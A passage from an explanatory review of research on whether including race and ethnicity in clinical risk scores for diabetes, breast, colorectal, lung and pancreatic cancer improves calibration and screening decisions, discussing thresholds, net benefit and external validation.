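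Coots and colleagues found that the two scores lead to different decisions for 16% of Asian, 7% of White, 4% of Hispanic and 3% of Black patients. Few decisions change for Black and Hispanic patients, even though the score without race underestimates their risk too, because most of them are above the 1.5% threshold with either score. Patients whose decision changes are mostly close to the threshold, so the loss in health is smaller than the miscalibration might suggest.

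The two papers' results for Asian and White patients differ by about two percentage points, which gives an idea of how much they depend on details of the model. Both papers also treat the race-aware score as the truth, so if that score puts someone on the wrong side of the 1.5% threshold by chance, the error counts against the race-unaware score.

Coots and colleagues also tried to close the gap without using race. They started with age and BMI and added sex, height, weight, waist circumference, highest lifetime weight, diabetes in close relatives, depression, income, health insurance and food security. The miscalibration persisted, though they show this only in a plot and do not say how much the added inputs reduced it. So these inputs do not explain the whole difference in risk between the groups, or identify a patient's group well enough to replace race in the model.

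Including income, insurance and food security, which are all social factors, was not enough to explain the differences. The Task Force's view that the differences are social in origin could still be right, because a few survey questions about a person's present circumstances are a crude measure of their circumstances over a lifetime.

### Where the 1.5% threshold comes from

Both papers take their threshold from *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States* (Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues, 2022). For that study, the researchers estimated diabetes prevalence by age, BMI and race among 19,335 NHANES participants. They took the prevalence among White adults who only just qualify for screening under the Task Force's rule, at age 35 and BMI 25, and looked for the BMI at which 35-year-olds in each other group have the same prevalence. They also kept BMI at 25 and looked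 for the age at which each group reaches that prevalence, as MDedge's *Screening for diabetes at normal BMIs could cut racial disparities* reports.

| Group | Diabetes at age 35 and BMI 25 (95% interval) | Equivalent BMI at age 35 (range) | Equivalent age at BMI 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.4% (1.0–2.0) | 25 | 35 |
| Hispanic | 3.0% (2.1–4.2) | 18.5 (below 18.5 to 24) | 25 |
| Black | 3.5% (2.7–4.7) | below 18.5 (below 18.5 to 23) | 21 |
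| Asian | 3.8% (2.8–5.1) | 20 (below 18.5 to 23) | 23 |

Because a BMI below 18.5 counts as underweight, the estimates, taken literally, mean that a policy equivalent to the one for White adults would screen nearly every Black and Hispanic adult from age 35. The ranges are wide, but none reaches 25. The American Diabetes Association's lower BMI cut-off of 23 for younger Asian adults is at the top of the range for Asian Americans, well above the best estimate of 20.

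The table also suggests that the effect of BMI differs by group. At a BMI of 25, diabetes is slightly more common among Asian adults than Black adults. But Black adults reach a rate of 1.4% at a lower BMI than Asian adults do, so their risk seems to fall less steeply as BMI falls. If so, each group would need its own BMI coefficient. However, the estimates are uncertain enough that this difference could be due to chance.

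The 1.5% threshold is rounded from the 1.4% in the first row. Aggarwal and colleagues accepted the Task Force's rule as right for White adults and calculated the equivalent for everyone else, rather than deriving a threshold from the harms and benefits of a test. If the rule is too strict or too lax for White adults, every figure in the table is also too strict or too lax. The interval around 1.4% is also wide. At 1.0%, finding one case would be worth 99 needless tests, and at 2.0% only 49.

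### People who already have a diagnosis

People who know they have diabetes are not candidates for screening, but these studies count them as cases. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues define diabetes as a positive blood test or an earlier diagnosis by a doctor. Coots and colleagues use the same survey, age range and threshold, and almost certainly the same definition. Aggarwal's prevalence figures also include diagnosed diabetes, since MDedge separately reports the share that was undiagnosed. Together, the prevalence and the undiagnosed share give the rate of diabetes among people without a diagnosis.

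| Group, ages 35 to 70 | All diabetes | Share of it undiagnosed | Undiagnosed diabetes among people without a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| Other Hispanic | 16.4% | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| Mexican American | 20.6% | 21.2% | 5.2% |
| Asian | 17.3% | 27.6% | 5.5% |
| Black | 20.7% | 22.8% | 5.6% |

Excluding people already diagnosed with diabetes lowers the rate in every group but widens the relative gap between groups. Diabetes, diagnosed or not, is 1.4 times as common among Asian adults as among White adults in this age range. Among people without a diagnosis, it is about three times as common, because White people with diabetes are much more likely to have been diagnosed. A race-unaware score may therefore have a larger relative error for people without a diagnosis, the group it is meant for, than the NHANES comparisons suggest.

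A bigger problem is that the 1.5% threshold is based on all diabetes, including cases already diagnosed. If an eighth of diabetes is undiagnosed among White 35-year-olds with a BMI of 25, as it is among White adults generally, then a prevalence of 1.4% means that about 0.18% have undiagnosed diabetes, and testing them would find one new case in roughly 570 tests. A clinic that estimated the risk of undiagnosed diabetes and offered a test above 1.5% would then be about eight times as strict as the rule the threshold comes from. The real factor is probably smaller, since younger adults see doctors less often and more of their diabetes may go unnoticed. Still, the 1.5% threshold needs to be used with the same definition of diabetes.

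Including diagnosed people can also distort the estimated effect of BMI. NHANES staff weigh participants during the survey, which may be years after a diagnosis, and diabetes and its treatment can change a person's weight. Someone who was heavy when the disease began may appear in the data as a thin person with diabetes.

Other studies have avoided this problem. *Clinical performance and health equity implications of the American Diabetes Association's 2023 screening recommendation* also uses NHANES, but only the adults without diagnosed diabetes. *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk in England* follows 1.47 million people whose health records showed no earlier diagnosis. It therefore counts only new cases, but a case enters the records only if a doctor tests for it.

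Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, also predicted new cases and fitted the same model with and without ethnicity. They used data on 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to estimate each person's risk of developing type 2 diabetes within five years. About 6.2% of Asian, 4.3% of Black and 2.0% of White participants developed it in that time. Without ethnicity, the model underestimated risk for Asian and Black participants, as in the American survey. The researchers corrected their results because models tend to perform better on the data they were fitted to.

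In an example from Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, doctors refer everyone with an estimated diabetes risk above 15% to a lifestyle programme that prevents 58% of cases. They measure benefit in units, where one unit is the difference between having untreated diabetes and not having it. With the model that includes ethnicity, Asian participants gained 55 units per 10,000 people compared with referring nobody, and White participants gained 7. Leaving ethnicity out reduced the gain for Asian participants by 32 units (95% interval 16 to 49), more than half.

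A more flexible machine-learning method performed about as well as logistic regression, and it also did better with ethnicity than without. In the Asian and Black groups, all versions of the logistic model, including those with ethnicity, gave estimates that were too high for high-risk people and too low for low-risk people. These groups made up only 2.1% and 1.6% of the participants, so there was little data for fitting the model to them.

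### Breast cancer: too high for Asian women, too low for Black women

In the diabetes studies, leaving race out leads to too little screening for Asian patients, but for breast cancer it leads to too much. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) refitted a score from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American mammography registries. The score estimates a woman's risk of developing advanced breast cancer, roughly stage II or higher, despite regular mammograms. Doctors can use it to decide whether she should have a mammogram every year instead of every two years, or extra imaging such as an MRI.

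The data cover 931,186 women aged 40 to 74 and about 3.3 million mammograms. Besides race and ethnicity, the inputs are age, family history, earlier biopsies, BMI and breast density. The table gives the results for the model without race. The first two columns of figures are cancers per 10,000 annual mammograms, and the last two are expected-to-observed ratios.

| Group | Observed | Predicted without race | Ratio, annual screening | Ratio, screening every two years |
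|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0 | 3.9 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| White | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| Hispanic | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| Other or multiple | 5.2 | 4.3 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Black | 8.3 | 5.1 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The error for Black women is by far the largest, and it is much too large to be explained by chance. With annual screening, the race-unaware score predicts about 117 advanced cancers among them, but the registries recorded 192. The overall rate in the data is about 4.4 per 10,000, so the other inputs, including obesity and dense breasts, account for less than a fifth of Black women's extra risk. The overestimate for Asian women is less certain. It is based on 72 cancers, its interval runs from 1.05 to 1.66, and with screening every two years the interval includes 1.

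Discrimination hardly changed, at 0.682 with race and 0.677 without, so someone who checked only this measure would conclude that race makes no difference. The change was small partly because about two thirds of the cancers were in White women, for whom the two versions give similar estimates. Also, all the women in one group have the same value for race, so adding it does little to rank them against each other. Within the Asian and Black groups, discrimination was slightly better without race, but the differences could be due to chance.

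Kerlikowske and colleagues sorted women into five categories by their six-year risk. With annual screening, leaving race out of the model reduced the share of Black women classified as intermediate or high risk from 58.5% to 24.1%. Among Black women who later had advanced cancer, the share in these categories fell from 75.3% to 47.5%. The share of Asian women classified as intermediate or high risk rose from 3.4% to 10.2%, and among those who later had advanced cancer, it rose from 6.1% to 16.7%.

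At the observed rate, about 50 of every 10,000 Black women would develop advanced cancer over six years. Including race in the model moves about 3,440 of the 10,000 into the upper two risk categories, and about 14 of the 50 cancers occur among them. Their risk is about 0.4%, just above the 0.38% cut-off for the intermediate category. By the same calculation, leaving race out moves about 680 of every 10,000 Asian women into a higher category. Two of them would develop advanced cancer, a risk of just under 0.3%, which is below the cut-off.

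Judged by the score's cut-offs, leaving out race leads to under-screening of Black women and over-screening of Asian women. But the cut-offs are percentiles of estimated risk, not fixed levels of risk. The intermediate category begins at the 75th percentile, and Kerlikowske and colleagues do not claim that extra imaging becomes worthwhile there. They acknowledge that including race would also send many more Black women who will never have advanced cancer for extra tests, which would lead to false alarms and biopsies. Even with race in the score, about 94% of the advanced cancers in Asian women occur below the intermediate category, which accurate estimates cannot prevent in a low-risk group.

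The direction of the error differs because Asian Americans have more diabetes than White Americans of the same age and BMI, but Asian American women have less advanced breast cancer than other women with the same risk factors. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*, averaged race out of existing lung cancer and heart disease models instead of refitting them. The resulting estimates were too low for Black people for both diseases and too high for Asian people for lung cancer. Risk estimates for Black patients are too low in every one of these comparisons in which the error is large, but that reflects the particular diseases compared, not a statistical rule.

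### Calibration by construction

When the breast cancer score included race, the expected-to-observed ratio was 1.00 in every group, for both annual and two-yearly screening. Kerlikowske and colleagues cite this good calibration as a reason to keep race in the score. But including a term for each group forces the ratio to 1.00 in the data used for fitting, even if the race terms capture only chance differences. Kerlikowske and colleagues did cross-validate the model by testing it on people left out of the fitting, but they describe this only for discrimination, meaning how well the score ranks people by risk.

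The ratios for the race-unaware version are better evidence than those for the race-aware version. Fitting a model without race forces the predicted and observed numbers of cases to match overall but not within each group, so a ratio of 0.61 for Black women reflects a real difference in the data. This design can therefore show that a race-unaware score is wrong within groups, but it is much weaker evidence that the race-aware score is right.

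In the NHANES studies, Coots and colleagues found that the race-aware estimates largely matched observed rates in each group, but neither they nor Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe testing the score on people outside the data used to fit it. With only three or four extra terms and 18,000 people, the score can fit little noise, so its estimates would probably be fairly accurate for new people from the same population. But patients at a particular clinic in 2026 may differ from people surveyed from 2011 to 2018, and the comparison doesn't test how accurate the estimates would be for them.

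### A test on patients left out of the fitting

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, did test their estimates on people left out of the fitting, and found a weaker case for including race. They studied 4,230 patients of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system, who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. The models predict whether the cancer will return within three years, which helps doctors decide how closely to monitor a patient. Monitoring these patients differs from screening healthy people, but the decision has the same form. The researchers split the patients into five parts and predicted the risk in each part with models fitted to the other four.

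The study compared four models. The first left out race, the second included race and let its effect vary with cancer stage, the third let race change the effect of every input, and the fourth was a separate model for each group. The cancer came back in 9.5% of White, 12.5% of Asian or Pacific Islander, 13.0% of Hispanic and 13.8% of Black patients.

The model without race was well calibrated overall but not among Black patients. Its calibration slope in this group, which measures how fast observed risk rises with estimated risk, was 1.51 instead of the ideal 1. A slope above 1 means that the estimates are too close together, so they are too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. An expected-to-observed ratio could miss this kind of error. Adding race and its interaction with stage to the model lowered the slope to 1.09.

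At a threshold of 5%, adding race to the model raised the share of recurrences it missed from 3.1% to 7.9% among White patients. It lowered that share from 8.3% to 7.0% among Black patients, from 10.0% to 1.6% among Asian patients and from 12.0% to 9.2% among Hispanic patients. Khor and colleagues regard this as an improvement in fairness. But in every group except White patients, adding race also put more of the patients whose cancer did not return above the threshold. Among Asian patients without a recurrence, the share above the threshold rose from 64.4% to 81.9%.

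Including race did not clearly improve the model's net benefit. Khor and colleagues report net benefit as a percentage of what a perfect model could achieve.

| Group | Without race | With race | Monitoring everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62.7 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Black | 72.5 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Hispanic | 65.2 | 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 65.7 | 67.5 | 62.3 |
| All patients | 65.4 | 64.6 | 59.8 |

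Including race helped Asian and Hispanic patients and hurt White and Black patients. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone was better than using either model. The differences involve very few patients, though. There were only about 76 recurrences among Black patients, so their loss of 1.6 points amounts to about one recurrence. Among Asian patients, missed recurrences fell from 10.0% to 1.6%, or from about six patients to one. The study is too small to show whether the race-aware model leads to better decisions, but it does show that better calibration within groups does not guarantee a measurable gain at a particular threshold.

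The two most flexible models did worse than the simpler ones. When race could change the effect of every input, the calibration slope fell to 0.83 overall and 0.58 among Asian patients, a typical sign that a model has fitted noise. Separate models for each group had similar problems. A group of 490 patients with about 60 recurrences is too small to fit such a model well. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues had over a hundred times as many people and fitted each group's model using data from similar people in other groups as well. Their separate models performed about as well as a single model with an ethnicity term.

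### When the outcome is itself a decision

Fitting a model with and without race cannot reveal errors in the outcome label, because both versions use the same label. Diabetes in NHANES is a relatively good label because the survey tests participants' blood whether or not a doctor has suspected the disease. Khor and colleagues had to infer recurrences from diagnosis codes and treatment patterns, and they say that mistakes in doing so could affect their findings about race in either direction.

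Adding race to a model is most dangerous when the label records a doctor's decision, such as whether to admit a patient. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compares models with and without race that predict which emergency patients doctors will admit. Adding race barely changed overall discrimination, from 0.838 to 0.839. But the share of admitted patients whom the model correctly identified fell from 53.5% to 43.2% for Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% for Hispanic patients. For White patients, it rose slightly, from 64.7% to 65.4%.

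Those changes would be expected if Black and Hispanic patients were admitted less often than White patients with similar recorded symptoms. If they needed hospital care less often, the race-aware model predicts need more accurately. If doctors admitted them too rarely, that model reproduces the doctors' mistake, and the race-unaware model partly corrects it. Both models were generally well calibrated within racial groups, but for admission, not for need, so distinguishing the two explanations would require an independent measure of how ill the patients were.

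### Differences within the groups

A race-aware score still averages over everyone in the same racial or ethnic category. Aggarwal and colleagues note that their sample was too small to examine differences within the groups. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* uses 2016 records from a Northern California health plan, with 283,110 White, 38,766 Filipino, 33,263 Chinese and 17,959 South Asian members aged 45 to 64. In every weight category, diabetes was more common among Asian than White adults, and among the Asian groups, Filipino and South Asian adults had the highest prevalence.

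If the same is true at a given age and BMI, a score with a single term for Asian patients will be too low for Filipino and South Asian patients and too high for Chinese patients. Adding the broad category would correct the average for Asian patients but leave these errors in place. In NHANES, a Chinese patient and a Filipino patient of the same age and BMI would both count as Asian and get the same estimate.

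## Checking existing screening tools against recorded diagnoses

Clinics apply a published risk score without refitting it, to patients who may differ in many ways from the people it was built on. Researchers can check how well this works by calculating the score for a new set of people and comparing the estimates with the diagnoses that doctors or registries record.

Checking an existing tool against recorded diagnoses involves no fitting to the new data, so good calibration is evidence that the tool works. In the breast cancer comparison, by contrast, including race forced the ratios to 1.00. But the check does not isolate the effect of leaving out race, so a low ratio in one group may come from that omission, outdated data or differences between the populations.

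Small groups make the ratios imprecise. With d recorded cases, the margin of error of an expected-to-observed ratio is roughly

$$\pm\frac{2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

as a fraction of the ratio. That is about 20% with 100 cases and 33% with 36.

### Three American diabetes tools

Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*, checked three tools on Black and White adults in NHANES. They used the six two-year survey cycles from 1999 to 2010 and included 9,987 adults (8,674 White and 1,313 Black) who had given a fasting blood sample and had no diabetes diagnosis. Unlike the NHANES studies in the previous section, this one therefore included only people who might need screening.

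Two of the three tools forecast diabetes. The Framingham Offspring Risk Score estimates the risk over eight years from sex, BMI, blood pressure, family history, blood glucose and blood fats. Its developers built it on a population that was 99% White. The ARIC model, named after the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities study, estimates the risk over nine years and includes age and race. The third tool, the Prediabetes Risk Test, is the one American health services use. It scores a person from −1 to 9 on things like age, weight and family history, and a score of 5 or more means a high risk of having diabetes or prediabetes now.

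NHANES interviews each person only once, so Cronjé and colleagues could not see which participants later developed diabetes. They instead compared each group's average predicted risk with national surveillance rates added up over the following eight or nine years. For the 1999–2000 participants, the Framingham score predicted that 7% of White adults and 6% of Black adults would develop diabetes by 2007. The surveillance figures were 5% for White adults and 8% for Black adults.

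| Tool | Uses race | Ratio, White adults | Ratio, Black adults | White ratio divided by Black ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham Offspring (first batch only) | No | 1.40 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| ARIC | Yes | 2.31 | 1.22 | 1.9 |
| Prediabetes Risk Test | No | 9.51 | 5.05 | 1.9 |

Only the Framingham score underestimated risk for Black adults. The other two tools overestimated it for both groups, and more so for White adults. A clinic that offered a blood test to everyone above a fixed ARIC estimate would therefore mainly over-screen, especially White patients. Cronjé and colleagues warn that Black adults may get too little preventive care as a result. That follows when places are limited, as in a lifestyle programme, because White people with inflated estimates would take places from Black people at higher risk, but not when everyone above the threshold can have the test.

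The Prediabetes Risk Test doesn't give a probability, so its high ratios are not forecasting errors in the usual sense. Cronjé and colleagues divided the share of people it flags, about half of all adults, by the share who developed diabetes over eight years. The test is also meant to find prediabetes, which affects roughly a third of American adults, so a ratio far above 1 is inevitable. But the test flags a slightly larger share of White than of Black adults, which does count against it, because undiagnosed diabetes was about three times as common among Black adults in the survey data that Aggarwal and colleagues used.

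The last column of the table shows that the relative gap between the groups is almost the same for all three tools, even though only one of them includes race. The paper does not discuss this similarity. For each tool, the average prediction is somewhat higher for White adults, while the surveillance rate is much higher for Black adults. The similarity suggests that much of the gap comes from the participants and surveillance rates, which all three comparisons share, rather than from any one formula.

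Age probably contributes. The Black participants were about five or six years younger than the White participants, which lowers their average prediction in any tool that uses age. But the surveillance rates that Cronjé and colleagues list are age-adjusted, so they describe what the rates would be if both groups had the same mix of ages. Comparing a younger group's predictions with rates for an older one makes the predictions look too low. Undiagnosed cases have the opposite effect. Surveillance misses them, which makes every ratio too high, and more so for Black adults if a larger share of their diabetes goes undiagnosed. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

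The study is therefore good evidence that these tools give the wrong overall level of risk, but weaker evidence of how much they favour one group. It also cannot show how many people get the wrong decision, which would require following individuals and comparing estimates with outcomes for those near the threshold.

### Six ethnic groups in Amsterdam

A Dutch study avoids some of these problems by measuring the inputs and the disease in the same people. Obura, van Valkengoed and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of Risk Assessment Models for Prevalent or Undiagnosed Type 2 Diabetes*, searched the literature for scores that estimate whether a person has diabetes now. They found 29, including the American score behind the Prediabetes Risk Test, that they could calculate for the 21,519 participants in HELIUS, a health study of Amsterdam residents aged 18 to 70. They identified diabetes from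 blood tests, medication and earlier diagnoses, and matched the definition to each score as closely as they could.

Disease rates varied much more than in most American comparisons. The last two columns give the lowest and highest discrimination among the scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Group | People | With diabetes | Lowest discrimination | Highest discrimination |
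|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 4,547 | 3.9% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Turkish | 3,598 | 11.4% | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Moroccan | 3,894 | 12.4% | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| African Surinamese | 4,119 | 14.4% | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Ghanaian | 2,326 | 14.4% | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| South Asian Surinamese | 3,035 | 22.2% | 0.66 | 0.83 |

Most of the scores ranked people reasonably well in every group, and best among the Dutch, but calibration was poor in almost every case. Only one score passed the researchers' statistical test of calibration, and only among Dutch participants, even though it was developed on an Asian population. Whether a score came from Asian, White or mixed data generally made no clear difference.

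Most of the scores overestimated diabetes in all six groups, particularly among people with high estimates. This suggests a shared cause, since the differences in diabetes rates between groups would more likely have made the scores too high for the Dutch and too low for the South Asian Surinamese. The scores may have been developed in places where diabetes was more common or was measured differently. Obura and colleagues shifted each score up or down to match the rate in Amsterdam, which helped, but the scores still did not pass the test.

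The study used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which checks whether the gaps between estimated and observed risk are larger than chance would produce. In a large sample, the test rejects scores whose errors are too small to matter, and it doesn't measure the size or direction of the errors. The results show that these scores need correcting before use in Amsterdam, but not how many people in each group would miss a needed test or get an unnecessary one.

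### One ethnic group in two places

Ethnicity and surroundings usually vary together, so a check of several groups in one city cannot easily separate their effects. In *Validation of prevalent diabetes risk scores based on non-invasively measured predictors*, Osei-Yeboah, Kengne and colleagues (2023) kept ethnicity the same and varied the place, testing six diabetes scores on 2,768 Ghanaians living in Europe and 2,075 living in Ghana. None had a diabetes diagnosis, but a blood test found diabetes in 5.5% of those in Europe and 3.4% of those in Ghana. The Ghanaians in Europe also had a higher average BMI (29.4 compared with 24.9).

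The scores again generally overestimated risk in both places, but how well they ranked people by risk depended on where those people lived. SUNSET, which includes ethnicity as an input, had the best discrimination in Ghana (0.78) and the worst in Europe (0.70). The Rotterdam score had a discrimination of 0.64 in Ghana and 0.72 in Europe.

Earlier work on the same participants found that Ghanaians in Europe were more likely to develop diabetes than rural Ghanaians with the same BMI. Osei-Yeboah and colleagues suggest that people in Ghana may be more physically active at a given weight. If so, no single correction for "Ghanaian" would be right in both places, because it would partly reflect how and where people live. Testing was also more common in Europe, where 46% of participants had taken a diabetes test in the previous two years, compared with 5% in Ghana. Where people get tested often,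 doctors have already found many of the cases, and a score built elsewhere may overestimate how many remain undiagnosed.

### Lung cancer scores that are too low but still choose better

Lung cancer screening uses a low-dose CT scan, and it makes sense only for people at fairly high risk. The Task Force recommends yearly scans for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked at least 20 pack-years (the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years) and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. A risk model could replace this rule by combining age and smoking history with other facts.

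*Performance of Lung Cancer Risk Prediction Models* (Feng, Guida and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 lung cancer risk models on 641,830 Americans aged 50 to 80 with a history of smoking. The data came from 12 long-running studies and included 585,787 White, 39,872 Black, 9,781 Hispanic and 6,390 Asian participants. For Black participants, 11 of the 16 models underestimated risk by more than a quarter (an expected-to-observed ratio below 0.75).

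Feng and colleagues then set each model's cut-off so that it selected as many people as the Task Force's rule, 38.0% of participants. On average, all 16 models selected fewer people per lung cancer than the rule did, and this number differed less between racial and ethnic groups. Epocrates' *Lung cancer risk models beat USPSTF criteria* (2026) reports 54.7 people per cancer with the rule, 36.5 with the best model, PLCOm2012, and 40.1 with the second best. Per 1,000 people scanned, that is about 27 cancers with PLCOm2012 and 18 with the rule.

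The two findings are compatible because a comparison with equal numbers depends only on how a model ranks people. If a model halved everyone's estimated risk, the cut-off would also halve, and the same people would get a scan. In this comparison, underestimation harms Black participants only to the extent that it is worse for them than for others. *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations* (Wong, 2026) reports that 15 of the 16 models also underestimated risk for White participants, though usually by less.

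Suppose a model's ratio of estimated to actual risk is 0.9 for White people and 0.7 for Black people at every level of risk, and that a threshold of 1% estimated risk selects the right number of people. White people then qualify at an actual risk of about 1.1% and Black people at about 1.4%. A Black smoker with an actual risk of 1.3% misses the scan, while a White smoker with a risk of 1.2% gets one. This is unjust if the same threshold should apply to everyone, but it affects only people whose actual risk is between about 1.1% and 1.4%. The Task Force's rule makes larger mistakes, such as excluding a 78-year-old with 19 pack-years while including a 50-year-old with 20. A model that corrects such mistakes can be better than the rule even if it is biased against one group.

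The comparison is less informative for programmes that use a fixed risk threshold, because the level of the estimates matters there as well as the ranking. Canadian provinces began using PLCOm2012 in their screening programmes in 2022. If a health system adopted one of these models for its ranking but kept a threshold meant for accurate estimates, it would under-screen Black smokers most.

Screening fewer people per cancer is also only one goal. Wong reports that the Task Force's rule selects 39% of White, 34% of Black and 28% of Hispanic and Asian participants. Only six of the 16 models both selected a larger share of Black participants than the rule did and caught more of their future cancers. No model meaningfully improved either figure for Hispanic or Asian participants. Feng and colleagues conclude that no strategy both performed best on every measure and reduced the differences between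 groups. *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups* confirms that a single threshold conflicts with equal error rates in lung screening too.

### Why the Asian and Hispanic results are uncertain

For Hispanic and Asian participants, most ratios in Feng's study were between about 0.85 and 1.25, which looks like good calibration, but these groups were small and other studies have found large errors. *External Validation of Lung Cancer Prediction Models Combining Epidemiological Predictors* tested a dozen models on Chinese smokers in Guangzhou. Even the best-calibrated model was off by about 20%, and PLCOm2012 was off by about 40%. Smokers in Guangzhou and Asian American smokers may differ in what they smoke, the air they breathe and how often doctors look for cancer, so knowing that both groups are Asian doesn't help much in predicting whether a model will fit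 them.

A ratio near 1 can also result from errors that cancel out. *Risk Model-Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities* checked PLCOm2012 in the Multiethnic Cohort, a large American study that began enrolling people in 1993. Physician's Weekly reports calibration slopes of 1.39 for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander participants, 1.66 for Japanese Americans and 2.45 for Latinos. Slopes above 1 mean that the risk estimates within each group are too close together, as they were among Black patients in the colorectal cancer study. The problem is greatest for Latinos.

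Some of the apparent error also depends on who volunteers for long-term health studies. When Feng and colleagues reweighted their participants, the ratios generally rose for Black and Hispanic people and fell for Asian people.

One result suggests that a model's origin can matter. Epocrates reports that ALARM, which was built on a Chinese population, discriminated better among Asian Americans than any model from a Western country. In Amsterdam, however, a score's origin made no clear difference. The two findings concern different diseases, and neither shows that a model from a similar population would be well calibrated.

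### Machine-learning models on health records

Newer models often run automatically on electronic health records, so a health system can estimate risk for hundreds of thousands of patients without asking them anything. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Kaiser Permanente Southern California. The model is a random survival forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it estimates a patient's chance of pancreatic cancer within 18 months. Its five inputs are age, abdominal pain, change in weight, change in a liver enzyme, and HbA1c; it does not use race.

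The researchers refitted the model to 801,239 patients from 2018 and 2019 and tested it on 350,677 patients from 2020. They also simulated live use by running it on 53 weekly batches of patients, although no doctor acted on the results. Refitting to recent data clearly improved overall calibration, but calibration remained worst for Black patients, whose risk the model underestimated. Chen and colleagues think this is because they trained the model on all groups together, although Black patients have a higher rate of pancreatic cancer. In the test data, about 11 per 10,000 Black patients developed it, compared with 8 per 10,000 White patients. The theory predicts this averaging problem for a race-unaware score.

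Only about one patient in nine had all five inputs on record, so the researchers tried three ways of handling missing data. With the best method, discrimination was 0.87 for Black patients and 0.84 for White patients. The model therefore ranked Black patients at least as well, and checking discrimination alone would not have revealed the miscalibration. The method that gave the best calibration for Black patients had worse discrimination, 0.80 instead of 0.87, and took more than six hours per weekly batch.

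The patient numbers show that the researchers selected the 1% of patients with the highest risk estimates separately within each group. Among these patients, there was one cancer for every 37 Black patients and one for every 51 White patients. These results look reassuring, but giving each group its own cut-off hides the effect of underestimating one group's risk. With one cut-off for everyone, fewer Black patients would qualify than their actual risk justifies. The study does not report how many fewer, and any figure would be imprecise because there were only about 36 cancers among Black patients.

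In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight inputs, including race and ethnicity, on 15,685 people in NHANES and tested it on 1,285,783 people in a national telephone survey. The tenth of people with the highest estimates all had estimates above 50%, but only 40% to 45% of them reported having diabetes. This may be partly because the researchers gave people with diabetes extra weight in training, which pushes estimates up. The outcome label also changed from blood tests in NHANES to self-reports in the telephone survey, so people with undiagnosed diabetes counted as healthy.

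Pall and colleagues reported results by age, sex and weight but not by race, because race and ethnicity were missing for 44.2% of the people in the telephone survey. Their stated rule was to fill gaps in a category with its most common value. If they did so for race, the model treated many people as members of the largest group whatever their actual race, and a race-aware score would give those from other groups the wrong estimate.

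### Models that read images or text

Jiang, Bennett and Colditz (2025), in *Validation of a Dynamic Risk Prediction Model Incorporating Prior Mammograms*, tested a model that estimates the risk of future breast cancer by comparing a woman's current mammogram with her earlier ones. Among 206,929 women in British Columbia's breast screening programme, it predicted cancer over five years about equally well across racial and ethnic groups. This finding is based on discrimination, meaning how well the model gives higher risk scores to women who develop cancer than to those who don't, so it doesn't show whether using one risk threshold would treat the groups alike.

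A case-control study cannot test whether a model's absolute risk estimates are right, because the researchers choose how many people with and without the disease to include. The share with the disease in the sample is therefore not the rate in the population. *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* compares three conventional breast cancer models in All of Us, a large American research programme. Predictions were generally closer to outcomes for White women than for Black and Hispanic women. Because of the study design, the paper presents its calibration results only as comparisons between groups and models.

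Researchers rarely check calibration, even without a breakdown by race. AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026) reports on a review of 91 new lung cancer models published between January 2020 and January 2026. Of these, 56 choose people for screening, and 26 of the 56 don't use a biomarker such as a blood protein. Researchers had checked the calibration of those 26 on outside data in only three studies. The other 35 models estimate whether a spot on a scan is cancer, and five of them had such a check. Fewer than half of the 91 had undergone any solid testing on outside data.

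The evidence is thinnest for language models, which doctors and patients can ask for risk estimates. Checks of these estimates against disease rates in each racial group are hard to find. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) examines language models' scores for the risk of psychiatric hospitalisation. But even if a model is reliable, in that it produces the same score each time, its scores can still be wrong for a whole group.

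The closest evidence comes from *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), in which four language models played patients of different races and backgrounds, and researchers compared the severity of their mental health symptoms with real population data. The simulated patients had more severe symptoms overall than the real population, and the real differences between racial groups mostly disappeared. The study was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected differences of the real size. Playing a patient is a different task from estimating a patient's risk, but if language models also miss most of the racial differences in diabetes risk, telling one that a patient is Asian would not prevent the errors of a score that ignores race.

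## How diagnoses, risk factors and race are recorded

Calibration studies compare estimated risks with recorded diagnoses. A patient's diabetes status, race and risk factors, such as whether their mother had diabetes, may be recorded or measured more accurately for one group than for another. Errors in these records can therefore create a gap on a calibration plot or hide a real one.

### Errors in the outcome label

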